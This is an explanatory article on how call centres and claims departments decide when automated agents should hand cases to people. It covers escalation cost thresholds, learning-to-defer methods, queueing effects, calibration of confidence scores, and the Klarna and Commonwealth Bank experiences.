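# When automated agents should hand cases to people: lessons from call centres and claims handling

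## How automated service passes cases to people

A call centre handles an organisation's customer enquiries in bulk, by telephone and now usually also by chat, email and text message. Its staff explain bills, trace deliveries, change bookings, hear complaints and pay refunds. A claims department at an insurer or a benefits agency receives requests for money, checks whether the policy or the law covers them, gathers evidence, and then pays, refuses or investigates. Both handle thousands of similar cases and a smaller number that are unusual, expensive or distressing. For decades they have given some of the routine cases to software, so they have had to decide when a person should take over.

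An automated agent is software that deals with a customer or a claim on its own. Escalation is the decision to move a case from the automated agent to a person, and a trigger is the event or signal that causes it. The handover is the transfer, including the time the customer waits and the information passed on with the case. Some cases never need a handover. Insurers call it straight-through processing when a claim goes from filing to payment with no person involved.

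### From keypad menus to language models

Call centres date from the 1960s, when private telephone exchanges first allowed staff to take customers' calls together in one room. The automatic call distributor, which queues calls and routes them to free staff, followed in the 1970s. Software began to deal with callers directly through interactive voice response (IVR). A recorded voice reads out a menu, the caller presses a key, and the system plays an account balance or puts the call in a queue. IVR became affordable in the early 1980s, once hard drives could store digitised speech cheaply. Later versions could recognise a limited set of spoken words.

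*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes interactive voice response (IVR) systems as static decision trees, deliberately rigid to keep them within company rules. A caller reached a person by choosing a branch that led to one or by running out of branches, and the designer set both routes in advance. Scripted chatbots brought the same arrangement to text, matching a customer's words to a list of topics and returning a prepared answer. They spread quickly, and ContactBabel's *The 2024 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2024) reports that 38% of web chats involved some automation, up from 15% in 2019.

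An automated agent built on a language model instead works in a loop. The model reads the customer's message, chooses a tool (such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund), reads the result and picks the next step. It repeats this until it finishes the task, fails, or needs something more from the customer. The software can now act on a customer's account as well as talk about it.

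*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agent at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, for customers whose bank card has not arrived. The first version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions added a step-by-step procedure, delivery tracking, access to customer records, detection of frustration, and finally the ability to send a replacement card, so the most common way of solving the problem no longer involved a handover. Over these versions, the share of customers' needs met without staff rose by 29 percentage points. Nubank changed many other things, including the length of the replies, so the ability to send replacement cards accounts for only part of that gain.

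Many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, according to Eric Keller, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026). But in Gartner's survey, 58% of the customers who use generative AI had used it to complete a task for them.

### What "narrow" means

Each automated agent in customer service has a narrow, fixed set of tasks and permissions. According to Gupta and colleagues, an agent usually has 5 to 15 tools. Nubank's card-delivery agent has three core tools, which read the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card. None of the three can raise a customer's credit limit, even if the customer asks. Permissions can also limit amounts, so a refund tool might reject anything above £100. An eligible case is one that the organisation allows the automated agent to attempt, and all other cases go to staff from the start.

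Some automated agents have an even smaller role. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes one that questions customers and routes them to the right place without trying to solve the problem. The paper reports precision and recall above 90% for its handovers, meaning that more than 90% of the cases the agent handed over belonged with a person, and that it handed over more than 90% of the cases that belonged with a person.

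Limits on tools determine what an automated agent can do, but the order of its actions matters too. A loan agent that approves an application before checking the risk breaks the rules even if it uses only permitted tools. Balaji and colleagues, who work at the call-centre software company Observe.AI, tested two ways of preventing this in 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. In one design, the model received the entire company procedure and every tool at once. In the other, a separate controller gave the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and moved on when the result met a set condition. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, its score was the share of details, such as account numbers, that the model supplied correctly.

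OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.56 on average when given the whole procedure at once and 0.72 with the step-by-step design. The gap was widest when a tool failed partway through (0.51 against 0.86). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models achieve, but the kind of error is more instructive. When given the whole procedure, the model often continued after a failed lookup or without a detail it needed, whereas the step-by-step design stopped. An automated agent that doesn't detect a missing step has no reason to hand the case to a person.

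### One refund request from start to finish

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop by chat that the kettle she ordered arrived cracked and that she wants her £40 back.

A case can go to a person before the automated agent replies. The shop lets the software attempt refunds for damaged goods, but sends any case that mentions injury straight to staff. If the customer had written that the kettle scalded her, the software would not have been allowed to attempt a refund.

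She mentions no injury, so the automated agent confirms her identity and looks for the order. Suppose it finds nothing, because she checked out as a guest with a different email address. It can ask for the order number, and if the search fails again, it should hand the case to a person. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nubank's agents transfer a conversation under three conditions: they can't retrieve the necessary data, the situation falls outside the written procedures, or they have low confidence in the reply they are about to give.

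The automated agent finds the order and compares it with the refund policy, which allows 30 days from purchase. The customer bought the kettle 34 days ago, but the courier delivered it a week late, and the policy has no rule for late deliveries. The automated agent must either act on its own reading of the policy or escalate the case. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes this as a comparison between the cost of carrying out a wrong decision and the cost of the labour that escalation uses. If the case is escalated, a supervisor could approve the refund in the background while the automated agent keeps talking to the customer, so a person need not take over the whole conversation.

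Three other routes to a person stay open throughout the chat. The customer can ask for one. In Salesforce's *State of Service*, a 2026 survey of 3,075 service professionals, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI allowed this at any point. Monitoring software may detect that the customer is losing patience and escalate the chat without a request. An employee watching several chats may also decide to step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, treats interventions by staff separately from escalations by the monitoring algorithm, because the conversation is in a different state when each occurs.

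If the connection drops after an automated agent calls a refund tool, the agent gets no answer, and if it tries again, the shop might pay twice. To prevent this, Nubank's engineers build every payment tool so that a repeated call has no further effect, and they let the agent confirm an outcome only after an explicit success message. If no such message arrives, a staff member has to check the payment.

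If the case goes to a person at any of these points, the customer joins a queue and the employee ideally receives the full conversation and the lookup results. Otherwise, the automated agent confirms the refund and closes the chat. A person may still get involved later, for example if a quality reviewer reads the transcript the next day or the customer writes again on Friday because the money has not arrived.

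### Measuring what happened

Suppose the shop's automated agent begins 1,000 contacts in a week. It passes 300 of them to staff. In another 150, the customer gives up and closes the chat. The agent solves the problem in the remaining 550. Suppose also that 60 customers return within seven days about the same problem.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Cases begun by the automated agent and passed to staff | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |
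| Containment rate | Cases that never reach staff, solved or not | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
| Resolution rate | Cases in which the customer's problem was solved | 550 of 1,000, or 55% |
| Repeat-contact rate | Customers who return with the same problem within a set time | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |

The 15-point gap between containment and resolution represents the 150 people who gave up, and a manager who looks only at containment will count them as successes. The industry often reports a similar measure called deflection. An executive at the software company Smarsh, quoted by Salesforce, said that automated agents deflect nearly 68% of the calls to its support portal. That figure alone does not show how many callers got what they needed.

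Resolution rates also depend on which cases are counted. The 55% includes only cases the automated agent solved by itself. If staff go on to solve 240 of the 300 cases they receive, the service as a whole has resolved 79%. Nubank's self-service rate likewise leaves out any case that needed a person. If the shop received 2,000 contacts that week and sent half of them directly to staff as ineligible, its software solved 27.5% of all contacts but still 55% of those it attempted.

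Repeat contact helps check whether problems counted as solved really were. If all 60 returning customers were among the 550, the software solved 490 problems, or 49%. Some studies, including the Alibaba experiment, measure repeat contact as the "retrial rate". In that experiment, chats that the automated agent finished alone had a retrial rate statistically indistinguishable from that of chats handled entirely by staff, but customers rated the automated chats lower. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* attributes the lower ratings to communication style, since the problems were apparently being solved.

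Satisfaction scores can also rise without any improvement in the software. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its automated agent's score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers to people and leaving the agent the easy ones. This lowers the self-service rate, so either number is hard to interpret without the other.

### How widely organisations use automated agents

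For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes in May and June 2026. Nine per cent of respondents worked for organisations that were scaling AI agents in service operations, a category somewhat wider than customer service. Only IT (12%), knowledge management and software engineering had higher shares. McKinsey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, which excludes keypad menus and scripted chatbots. Among respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one function, compared with 22% of those from smaller companies.

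Other published figures are much higher. Salesforce, which sells agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions in other systems), reports that 66% of service organisations use it, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce surveyed only people who work in service and asked about any use, whereas McKinsey counted only organisations that had moved beyond experiments and pilots. Both figures may well be accurate, but McKinsey's is the better guide to how many organisations have automated agents doing a substantial part of the work.

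### Why other fields can learn from this one

Customer service handles so many cases that even rare failures can be counted. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that experts assessed 722 segments of a deployed support agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% of them, or about five. That is too few to show much about what causes such errors. Balaji and colleagues report that their step-by-step design handles more than 6,000 calls a day; if the same rate held per call, there would be about forty critical errors daily. High volume also lets a company test changes on a small share of its customers. Nubank released each new version of its card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic before widening the release, so a bad escalation rule would have reached few customers.

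Results arrive quickly as well. A refund reaches the customer's account within days or it does not, and a customer whose problem persists tends to come back. But quick results are a limited guide to quality. The company behind *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* monitored its agent for about five weeks after launch, and the mean daily satisfaction score stayed between 4.08 and 4.10. An average that steady would hide a handful of serious mistakes, and the company kept its expert reviewers at work after the launch. In *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, Veiga (2026) quotes the industry analyst Bob Laliberte, who calls contact centres a proving ground for agentic AI partly because their failures are so visible. Failures are less visible, though, when customers give up without complaining.

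Call centres have been passing calls from automated systems to people for about forty years. Designers of telephone menus in the 1980s had to decide how many wrong keys a caller could press before the system transferred them to an operator, and whether the menu should mention the operator. Callers have disliked these menus for most of that time, often because they suspected that the company was using them to avoid paying someone to answer the phone.

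## Calculating when a case should go to a person

A company saves money when software, rather than an employee, answers a customer, but loses some of it when the software gets the answer wrong. If a manager can estimate both amounts, a short calculation shows when a case should go to a person.

### The cost rule

Suppose an automated agent has an answer ready, and p is the probability that the answer is wrong. An error costs the company C, which covers money paid out by mistake, the customer's second call and perhaps the loss of the customer. If the automated agent acts, the expected cost is p × C. If it escalates, the company pays S for staff time, and the employee may also get the case wrong, with probability h. The expected cost of escalating is therefore S + h × C, and escalating is cheaper when

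p × C > S + h × C.

Dividing both sides by C gives the escalation threshold:

p > S/C + h.

Suppose that at a hypothetical company, staff time costs $6 per case, an error costs $40, and people err 5% of the time. Sending a case to a person then costs an average of $8, made up of $6 for staff time and $2 for errors. The software's answer costs the same on average when its risk of error is 20% (8/40), so any case with a higher risk should go to a person.

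| Situation | Staff time | Queueing cost | Cost of an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | $6 | none | $40 | (6 + 2)/40 = 20% |
| Peak hours | $6 | $4 | $40 | (6 + 4 + 2)/40 = 30% |
| Costly error | $6 | none | $400 | (6 + 20)/400 = 6.5% |
| Costly error at peak | $6 | $4 | $400 | (6 + 4 + 20)/400 = 7.5% |

At peak hours, each additional case makes other customers wait, at a cost of $4 in the example. An answer with a 25% risk of being wrong would therefore go to a person when it is quiet but straight to the customer when it is busy. If an error costs $400, the queue has little effect on where the case should go.

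The threshold never falls below the human error rate, however expensive errors become. If the software is wrong 4% of the time on some type of case and people are wrong 5%, escalating costs more and produces more errors. If an error costs less than about $6.30, paying an employee to handle the case isn't worthwhile even when the software's answer is certainly wrong.

Small misjudgements of risk near the threshold cost little. At a 22% risk, letting the software answer costs $8.80 on average, compared with $8 for handing the case to a person. At a 60% risk it costs $24, so software that badly underestimates its risk is much more expensive than software that is slightly off.

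The rule assumes that an error costs the same whoever makes it, and that people are equally reliable on every case. But cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If staff err 15% of the time on ambiguous cases, the threshold for those cases is 30%, even with no queue. The rule also covers only the risk of a wrong answer, and an angry customer may need a person even when the answer is right.

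### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow worked out the core of this calculation for pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns an input, such as a scanned letter, to a category. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the machine may also reject an input, leaving it unclassified. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) sets out the costs behind what is now called Chow's rule. A correct answer usually costs nothing, an error costs the most, and a rejection costs something in between. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. In the invented company, escalating a case costs 0.2 times as much as an error (8/40), so the software should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

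Chow also derived a general relation between the share of inputs a system rejects and the share it gets wrong. For example, answers at the threshold are wrong 20% of the time, so escalating another 100 of them removes 20 software errors and adds 5 human ones. The company spends $600 on staff to avoid a net 15 errors that would also have cost it $600, so 20% is the right place to stop.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, as if the person taking over were equally good at everything. "Learning to defer" drops that assumption. The system uses records of people's decisions to learn where they do better than the software. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2018.

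*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a classifier to decide when to hand a case to a person. The classifier gets one additional output, so a model that sorts images into ten categories has an eleventh output that means "defer". Each training example contains the correct answer and the person's answer. Training always pushes the model towards the correct category, and also pushes it towards "defer" if the person was right. After many examples, the "defer" score reflects how often people are right on similar cases, and the model defers when that score is higher than its highest category score.

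Suppose the invented company's software is wrong 30% of the time on both disputed delivery dates and blurred photographs of receipts. Staff can ring the courier, so they are wrong on only 5% of the delivery disputes, but they can't read the receipts either and are wrong on 40% of those. A rule based only on the software's chance of error would escalate both. If the rule also uses a separate staff error rate for each type of case, the thresholds are 20% for deliveries and 55% for receipts, so only the delivery disputes should go to staff. Training a model this way can also focus it on the cases that people find difficult, which helps most when training data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70% of the time, against 62% for a system that estimated the model's and the expert's reliability separately and compared them.

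However, higher accuracy can require much more human work. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person using the recorded answers of real annotators, who were right about 95% of the time. Their system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the comparison system, but it answered only 52% of cases itself, while the comparison system answered 79%. The experiment put no price on human time. At the invented company's prices, 100 cases would cost about $438 with the more accurate system and $320 with the other. If each error cost $400, the more accurate system would be cheaper, at about $1,770 against $2,090. Mozannar and Sontag's method can include a charge for each deferral, and a call centre would need to set one.

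Deferral can also change which groups the errors affect. On a set of about 25,000 tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets as hateful or offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When the comparison system divided the work between them, the gap rose to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. A company therefore needs to check error rates by customer group for the whole service, because checking the software and the staff separately would have missed this increase.

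The 2020 training method and several of its successors also have a theoretical weakness. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that they are not guaranteed to find a model that divides the work without errors, even when one of the chosen type exists.

### The first tier as a gatekeeper

The cost rule assumes a wrong answer is final, but in many services a failed first attempt only delays the customer, who then sees someone more skilled. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and then either treats it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed with more complex problems. The paper calculates the best referral rate for the firm, given the cost of treatment at each tier.

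If an attempt by first-tier software costs $1 and a specialist costs $10, the attempt pays for itself whenever it has more than a 10% chance of success. If a failed attempt also wastes $5 worth of the customer's time and patience, the required chance rises to 40%. A company that leaves out this loss will set its software to attempt too many cases.

Shumsky and Pinker then considered a gatekeeper who knows more than the firm about the difficulty of each case and about their own ability, and whose pay therefore affects how often they refer cases. A bonus tied only to the referral rate does not always produce the best result for the firm, which may also need to pay for the number of customers served. With an automated agent, the supplier is the one paid. A supplier that earns a fee for each case kept away from staff has a reason to make escalation rare, even for cases that should be escalated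 under the cost rule.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, extended the gatekeeper model to chatbots after interviewing BlackBeltHelp, which runs customer service for universities and colleges. Its clients pay to train the chatbot but not for each request it resolves, so the company doesn't earn more by keeping cases away from staff. In the model, customers choose between a chatbot and front-line staff, and both can pass a case to an expert. The chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it works through every solution in its program before it transfers the customer.

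In one numerical example, a firm without a chatbot makes the most profit, 1.70 per period, with three front-line employees who transfer every customer whose problem they don't solve on the first attempt. Adding a chatbot that solves about 30% of requests raises profit to 2.40 with no other change. Profit is highest, at 2.82, if the firm then switches to two employees who never transfer anyone, because the chatbot handles enough requests for them to spend longer on each customer. Dada and colleagues chose the wages and training costs themselves, so the size of the gain is illustrative, but the example shows that a firm should recalculate its staff's transfer rules when it introduces software.

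### How queues move the threshold

The worked example used a fixed queueing cost of $4. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, instead calculate this cost from the state of the queue. A case that joins the queue waits behind the cases already there and delays those that arrive later. Wang and Rachev call the resulting increase in future costs the shadow price of capacity. A case should be escalated when the expected cost of the software's error is at least the cost of the review plus this shadow price. Each additional case adds at least as much future cost as the one before, so the threshold rises or stays level as the backlog grows.

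Sending a case to a person can delay later cases even when the queue is empty, because the next case may arrive before staff have finished. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, ran experiments with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If cases never had to wait, the software should escalate any case with more than a 25% risk of error. But the experts finish a review in only 35% of rounds, so the optimal threshold is at least about 31%, and it rises as cases accumulate.

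The threshold should also change when the software becomes less reliable, for example because it still applies an old returns policy. Wang and Rachev found that more answers are then wrong, which favours escalation, but staff can also expect more cases, which makes their time scarcer. If the first effect is larger, the threshold should fall. A company can change the threshold at once, whereas retraining the software can take hours or weeks.

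No threshold can make up for too few staff. Suppose software receives 600 cases an hour and the company's safety standard requires a person to review the riskiest 10%, or 60 cases an hour. Ten employees who each review five an hour will fall ten cases further behind every hour. Wang and Rachev proved that a company in this position must either let the queue grow without limit or break its own standard. It can avoid both only by adding staff or accepting fewer cases.

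*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) considers a company that pays each time it uses its chatbot. The paper's method turns the chatbot on for a type of request once the staff backlog for that type is long enough to justify the expense. In the simulated example, a single employee would need about two and a half times the available hours to handle everything alone, and about 68% of those hours with the chatbot always on. The method did better than leaving the chatbot always on or always off. However, those two fixed policies also ignored the backlog when assigning the employee's work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of switching the chatbot on and off.

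These effects concern the queue for the person who receives the case, whereas a queue at the first tier has the opposite effect. In *Gatekeepers at work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes studied a maternity unit where midwives decided whether to call in a specialist. They found that midwives with more patients referred at a higher rate. Dada and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model, where an employee who transferred customers once the waiting room was half full earned the firm nearly the maximum profit. An automated agent can serve practically any number of customers at once, so only the queue for staff should affect its threshold.

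The models by Saketos and colleagues, Wang and Rachev, and Dada and colleagues all leave out the chance that the person is wrong, which is part of the basic rule. A company that took its threshold directly from one of them would escalate too often, by about 5 percentage points in the worked example.

### Whether a confidence score is a probability

A 20% threshold is useful only if the software can identify the answers that have a 20% risk of being wrong. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. To check this, staff review a sample of answers at each score and count the errors. Low thresholds need large samples. Staff would have to review roughly 1,000 answers to estimate an error rate of about 6.5% to within 1.5 percentage points.

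The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it how sure it is. But the model generates that number like the rest of its reply, by predicting likely text. It does not look up how often similar answers proved wrong, so "90%" may reflect how people write about such questions more than the model's record on them. The number also can't reflect facts missing from the conversation, such as a policy that changed last week. Stated confidence may still help to rank answers, if errors are more common at low scores. But a company has to measure the error rate at each score on its own cases before comparing scores with a threshold.

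Repeated sampling has the software answer the same question several times and uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence score, so the model doesn't have to be asked for a number. Saketos and colleagues tested this with 20 answers per question from two small Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement was informative about whether an answer was correct. The smaller model's scores were close to calibrated on school arithmetic, while the larger model's high scores were too high and its low scores too low.

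The score was almost useless on medical exam questions. Below 100%, accuracy barely varied with the level of agreement. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer all 20 times. At the invented company, a 21% risk of error is just above the ordinary threshold. Even the larger model's unanimous answers should therefore go to a person, but software that treated unanimity as certainty would never escalate them.

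Saketos and colleagues also measured the effect of this mistake over 100,000 questions. They calculated each method's additional cost compared with an ideal policy based on the true accuracy at every level of agreement. On the medical questions, treating agreement as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times the additional cost of their best learning method. The gap was generally much smaller on the mathematics problems. Current frontier models are far more capable than these two, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to them. The difference between subjects is more useful, since a company can't assume that a score which works for billing questions will also work for warranty claims.

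Learning the software's true accuracy during operation is difficult because the feedback is incomplete. When the software escalates a case, an employee supplies the right answer, but when it answers the customer itself, it often gets no correction. A few lucky results at one confidence level can therefore lead it to stop escalating such cases, and it then never collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Lykouris and Weng (2024) worked with the same restricted feedback in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. Saketos and colleagues address the problem by estimating cautiously, assuming low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. A call centre could get a similar benefit by having staff check a random sample of the answers its software sent without help.

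### Classifiers and fixed rules

Sampling 20 answers costs roughly 20 times as much as generating one, and the software must detect whether two answers agree. That is easy for "refund" or "no refund" and harder for a paragraph of advice. A company can instead train a separate classifier on past cases to predict whether the automated agent's answer will be wrong. The classifier learns from actual outcomes and can use information that isn't in the conversation, such as the age of the account. But it needs a large set of checked cases, and its scores become unreliable when products or policies change.

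Many escalation rules do not use probability. Nubank has three conditions for a transfer: low confidence in the reply, missing data, and a situation the written procedures do not cover. Only the first requires estimating uncertainty, because the software can detect missing data directly and the procedures define which situations they cover. According to Dada and colleagues, developers also commonly limit the number of attempts a chatbot makes before it transfers the customer.

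The cost rule can help set such limits. Suppose a review of past refunds shows that the software gets 10% of them wrong and staff get 5% wrong, and that a wrong decision costs the amount of the refund. Escalating saves 5% of the refund on average and costs $6 in staff time, so it saves money on refunds above $120. A company could send every refund above $120 to a person without estimating the risk of any single case. But this limit treats all refunds of the same size alike. A $30 refund with a 60% risk of error would stay with the software at an expected cost of $18, compared with $7.50 if an employee handled it.

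## How companies and public agencies set their escalation rates

Under the cost rule, a company sets a risk threshold, and the escalation rate is the share of cases whose risk exceeds it. A company can also start by promising a containment rate or fixing the number of staff, then let the software escalate only as many cases as that allows.

Working backwards from a containment target can look cheaper than it is. Suppose the invented company from the previous section receives 1,000 cases a week. The software has a 5% risk of error on 600 of them, 15% on 200, 30% on 100 and 60% on the last 100. With a threshold of 20%, the company escalates 200 cases. If a manager has promised 90% containment, only the 100 riskiest can go to staff. Spending on staff falls from $1,200 to $600, but customers receive 25 more wrong answers at $40 each, so the total cost rises by $400 a week. The $600 saving appears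 in the service department's budget, but few managers will look for the extra $1,000, which is spread across mistaken refunds, second calls and lost customers.

The public accounts of Klarna and Commonwealth Bank describe savings and call volumes, but no comparison with the cost of wrong answers.

### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with staff. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that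 year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered. The trade publication CX Dive (2025) described the company as turning back to people. Klarna had started a pilot to recruit students, professionals and others to work remotely at hours they chose, and it promised that customers could always speak to a person. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said customers had grown frustrated with impersonal replies and limited access to staff.

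Siemiatkowski soon rejected this reading. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, quotes him as saying that the assistant still dealt with 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, and was taking on harder ones. It could now tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, which it could not do at launch. The new recruits would handle the more demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

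In both February 2024 and May 2025, Klarna said its assistant handled two-thirds of chats, which supports the denial. But Siemiatkowski also meant what he admitted about quality. He told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025), and he made a similar point in February 2026. If the share held, people handled about the same portion of chats after the correction as before it. Klarna changed which people answered those chats and promised a person to any customer who wanted one.

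Klarna's published figures are hard to compare over time. In 2024 the company counted about 3,300 conversations a month for each of the 700 staff, while in 2025 Siemiatkowski counted about 1,600 errands a month for each of the 800. The number may be lower because an errand can take several conversations, because the remaining work became harder, or because Klarna changed its method. Klarna reported the same 25% fall in repeat inquiries in both years, and the 82% improvement in response times it reported in 2025 matches the original drop from 11 minutes to 2, so it may have been repeating results from the first month. The 25% is also ambiguous without the starting level, since it could mean a fall from 20% of customers to 15%, or from 4% to 3%.

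Klarna's accounts provide a longer record. They report customer service together with operations, so they show the cost of the assistant's work only roughly.

| Period | Customer service and operations | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | not given |
| 2023 | $240 million | down 16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | down 15% |
| July to September 2025 | $53 million | up 20% |
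| April to June 2026 | $58 million | up 14% |

The newsletter Fintech Takes (2025) used annual figures from Klarna's stock-market filing to show that costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the launch year. Some of the later saving would therefore probably have happened without the assistant. The quarterly figures come from Klarna (2025) and Klarna (2026).

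In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). He was comparing costs with what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, so the company could save money even as its costs rose. The number of active users had grown by 32% in a year, faster than service costs. But by the second quarter of 2026, service costs had risen by 14% in a year and active customers by 8%, so the cost per customer was up by about 5%, although revenue grew faster than either. Better-paid staff or more complicated products could explain the increase. Klarna's results for that quarter include neither the assistant's share of chats nor an escalation rate, so they don't show whether more customers were reaching people.

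It is also unclear how Klarna arrived at two-thirds. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, customers can now ask for a person or request a callback if the assistant cannot solve their problem. After customers contact first-line support, Klarna surveys them about whether it resolved the problem and how satisfied they were. However, it had not yet set a target with a deadline and a measurable outcome for its effects on consumers. The company did not disclose a threshold, a target rate or a calculation in any of these statements. Siemiatkowski's remarks suggest that Klarna first automated as much as it could to save money, then adjusted after quality fell. When customers can always insist on a person, the escalation rate depends partly on how many do.

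Another company would be unwise to copy Klarna's two-thirds figure. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski admitted Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and lists of common questions. Many customers contacted it just to ask whether they had paid. A company whose app already answers that question clearly would receive fewer easy chats. Its automated agent would handle a smaller share of the rest, but its service might still be better.

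### When the staffing plan comes first

Decisions about staff numbers also limit the escalation rate, even if nobody calculates the limit. If a company receives 10,000 cases a week and each employee can handle 150, twenty employees can take 30% of the cases. Cutting eight of those jobs lowers the maximum sustainable escalation rate to 18%. If more cases than that need a person, customers will wait longer until some of them give up.

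In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising. The bank dropped the plan in August. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported in *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) that calls to staff had risen after the bot's launch.

Even if the bank's figure was right, it was a weak basis for cutting 45 roles. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls would free all of that time only if each call took about 51 minutes. At a more typical ten minutes a call, the reduction would have freed about 330 hours, equivalent to about nine full-time jobs. The staff may have had other duties, or the bank may have expected calls to keep falling.

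Call volumes also change with interest rates, outages and the time of year, so a fall after a bot's launch may have other causes. A bank could check by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff for a few weeks and comparing how often the two groups ended up speaking to a person, including anyone who rang again.

Salesforce made a much larger cut. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had helped the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If staff had kept working at the same pace on the same kinds of case, the work reaching them would have fallen by about 44%. The escalation rate could have changed by a different amount. If the number of customers grew, for instance, the remaining staff would be handling a smaller share of a larger total.

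A company's headcount may not show the effect of automation on service jobs at all. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. Without hiring, departures at that rate would take the company below 2,000 in two years (3,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,920), so the plan leaves room for some hiring. But most of the people whose work the assistant took over were never Klarna employees. CX Dive reported in February 2026 that Siemiatkowski had told a podcast that outsourcing companies employed these people and moved them to other clients, and that nobody had lost a job. That would be difficult to verify from outside, and Klarna's headcount can't be used to check it because it never included these workers.

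Some companies have found that they cut too many jobs. Careerminds, which sells career-transition services, surveyed 600 human resources workers who had taken part in layoffs during the previous year. Huxiu's report of the February 2026 results says 54.6% of companies had found the AI layoffs not worthwhile because the software needed more human supervision than expected. Among companies that had made such layoffs, 35.6% had since refilled more than half the jobs. Only 8.4% of respondents said the reorganisation had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again.

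The survey covers all kinds of work, and Careerminds has a commercial interest in how companies handle layoffs, so its percentages are weak evidence about call centres. Robert Half, a recruitment company, put the share of companies that had restored the same or similar jobs after AI-related cuts lower, at 32%. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, notes that nobody really knows how common such reversals are. Still, the reason Careerminds' respondents gave is relevant to escalation, because a staffing plan that counts only the cases handed over will leave out the people who check the software's work.

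Restored jobs may also be worse than the ones that were cut. The research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, with some of the work moving abroad or to lower-paid staff, according to Huxiu. A company that rehires this way has people to accept handovers again, but it may not regain the knowledge needed to resolve the cases. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, told CX Dive that Klarna had lost service staff with institutional knowledge in its earlier cuts.

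### Public telephone lines

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, both use bots on their telephone lines. At such agencies, a wrong answer often harms the caller more than the agency. Klarna loses business if a shopper tires of its assistant and pays another way, but people who give up on a benefits line have nowhere else to claim, and the agency may even spend less as a result.

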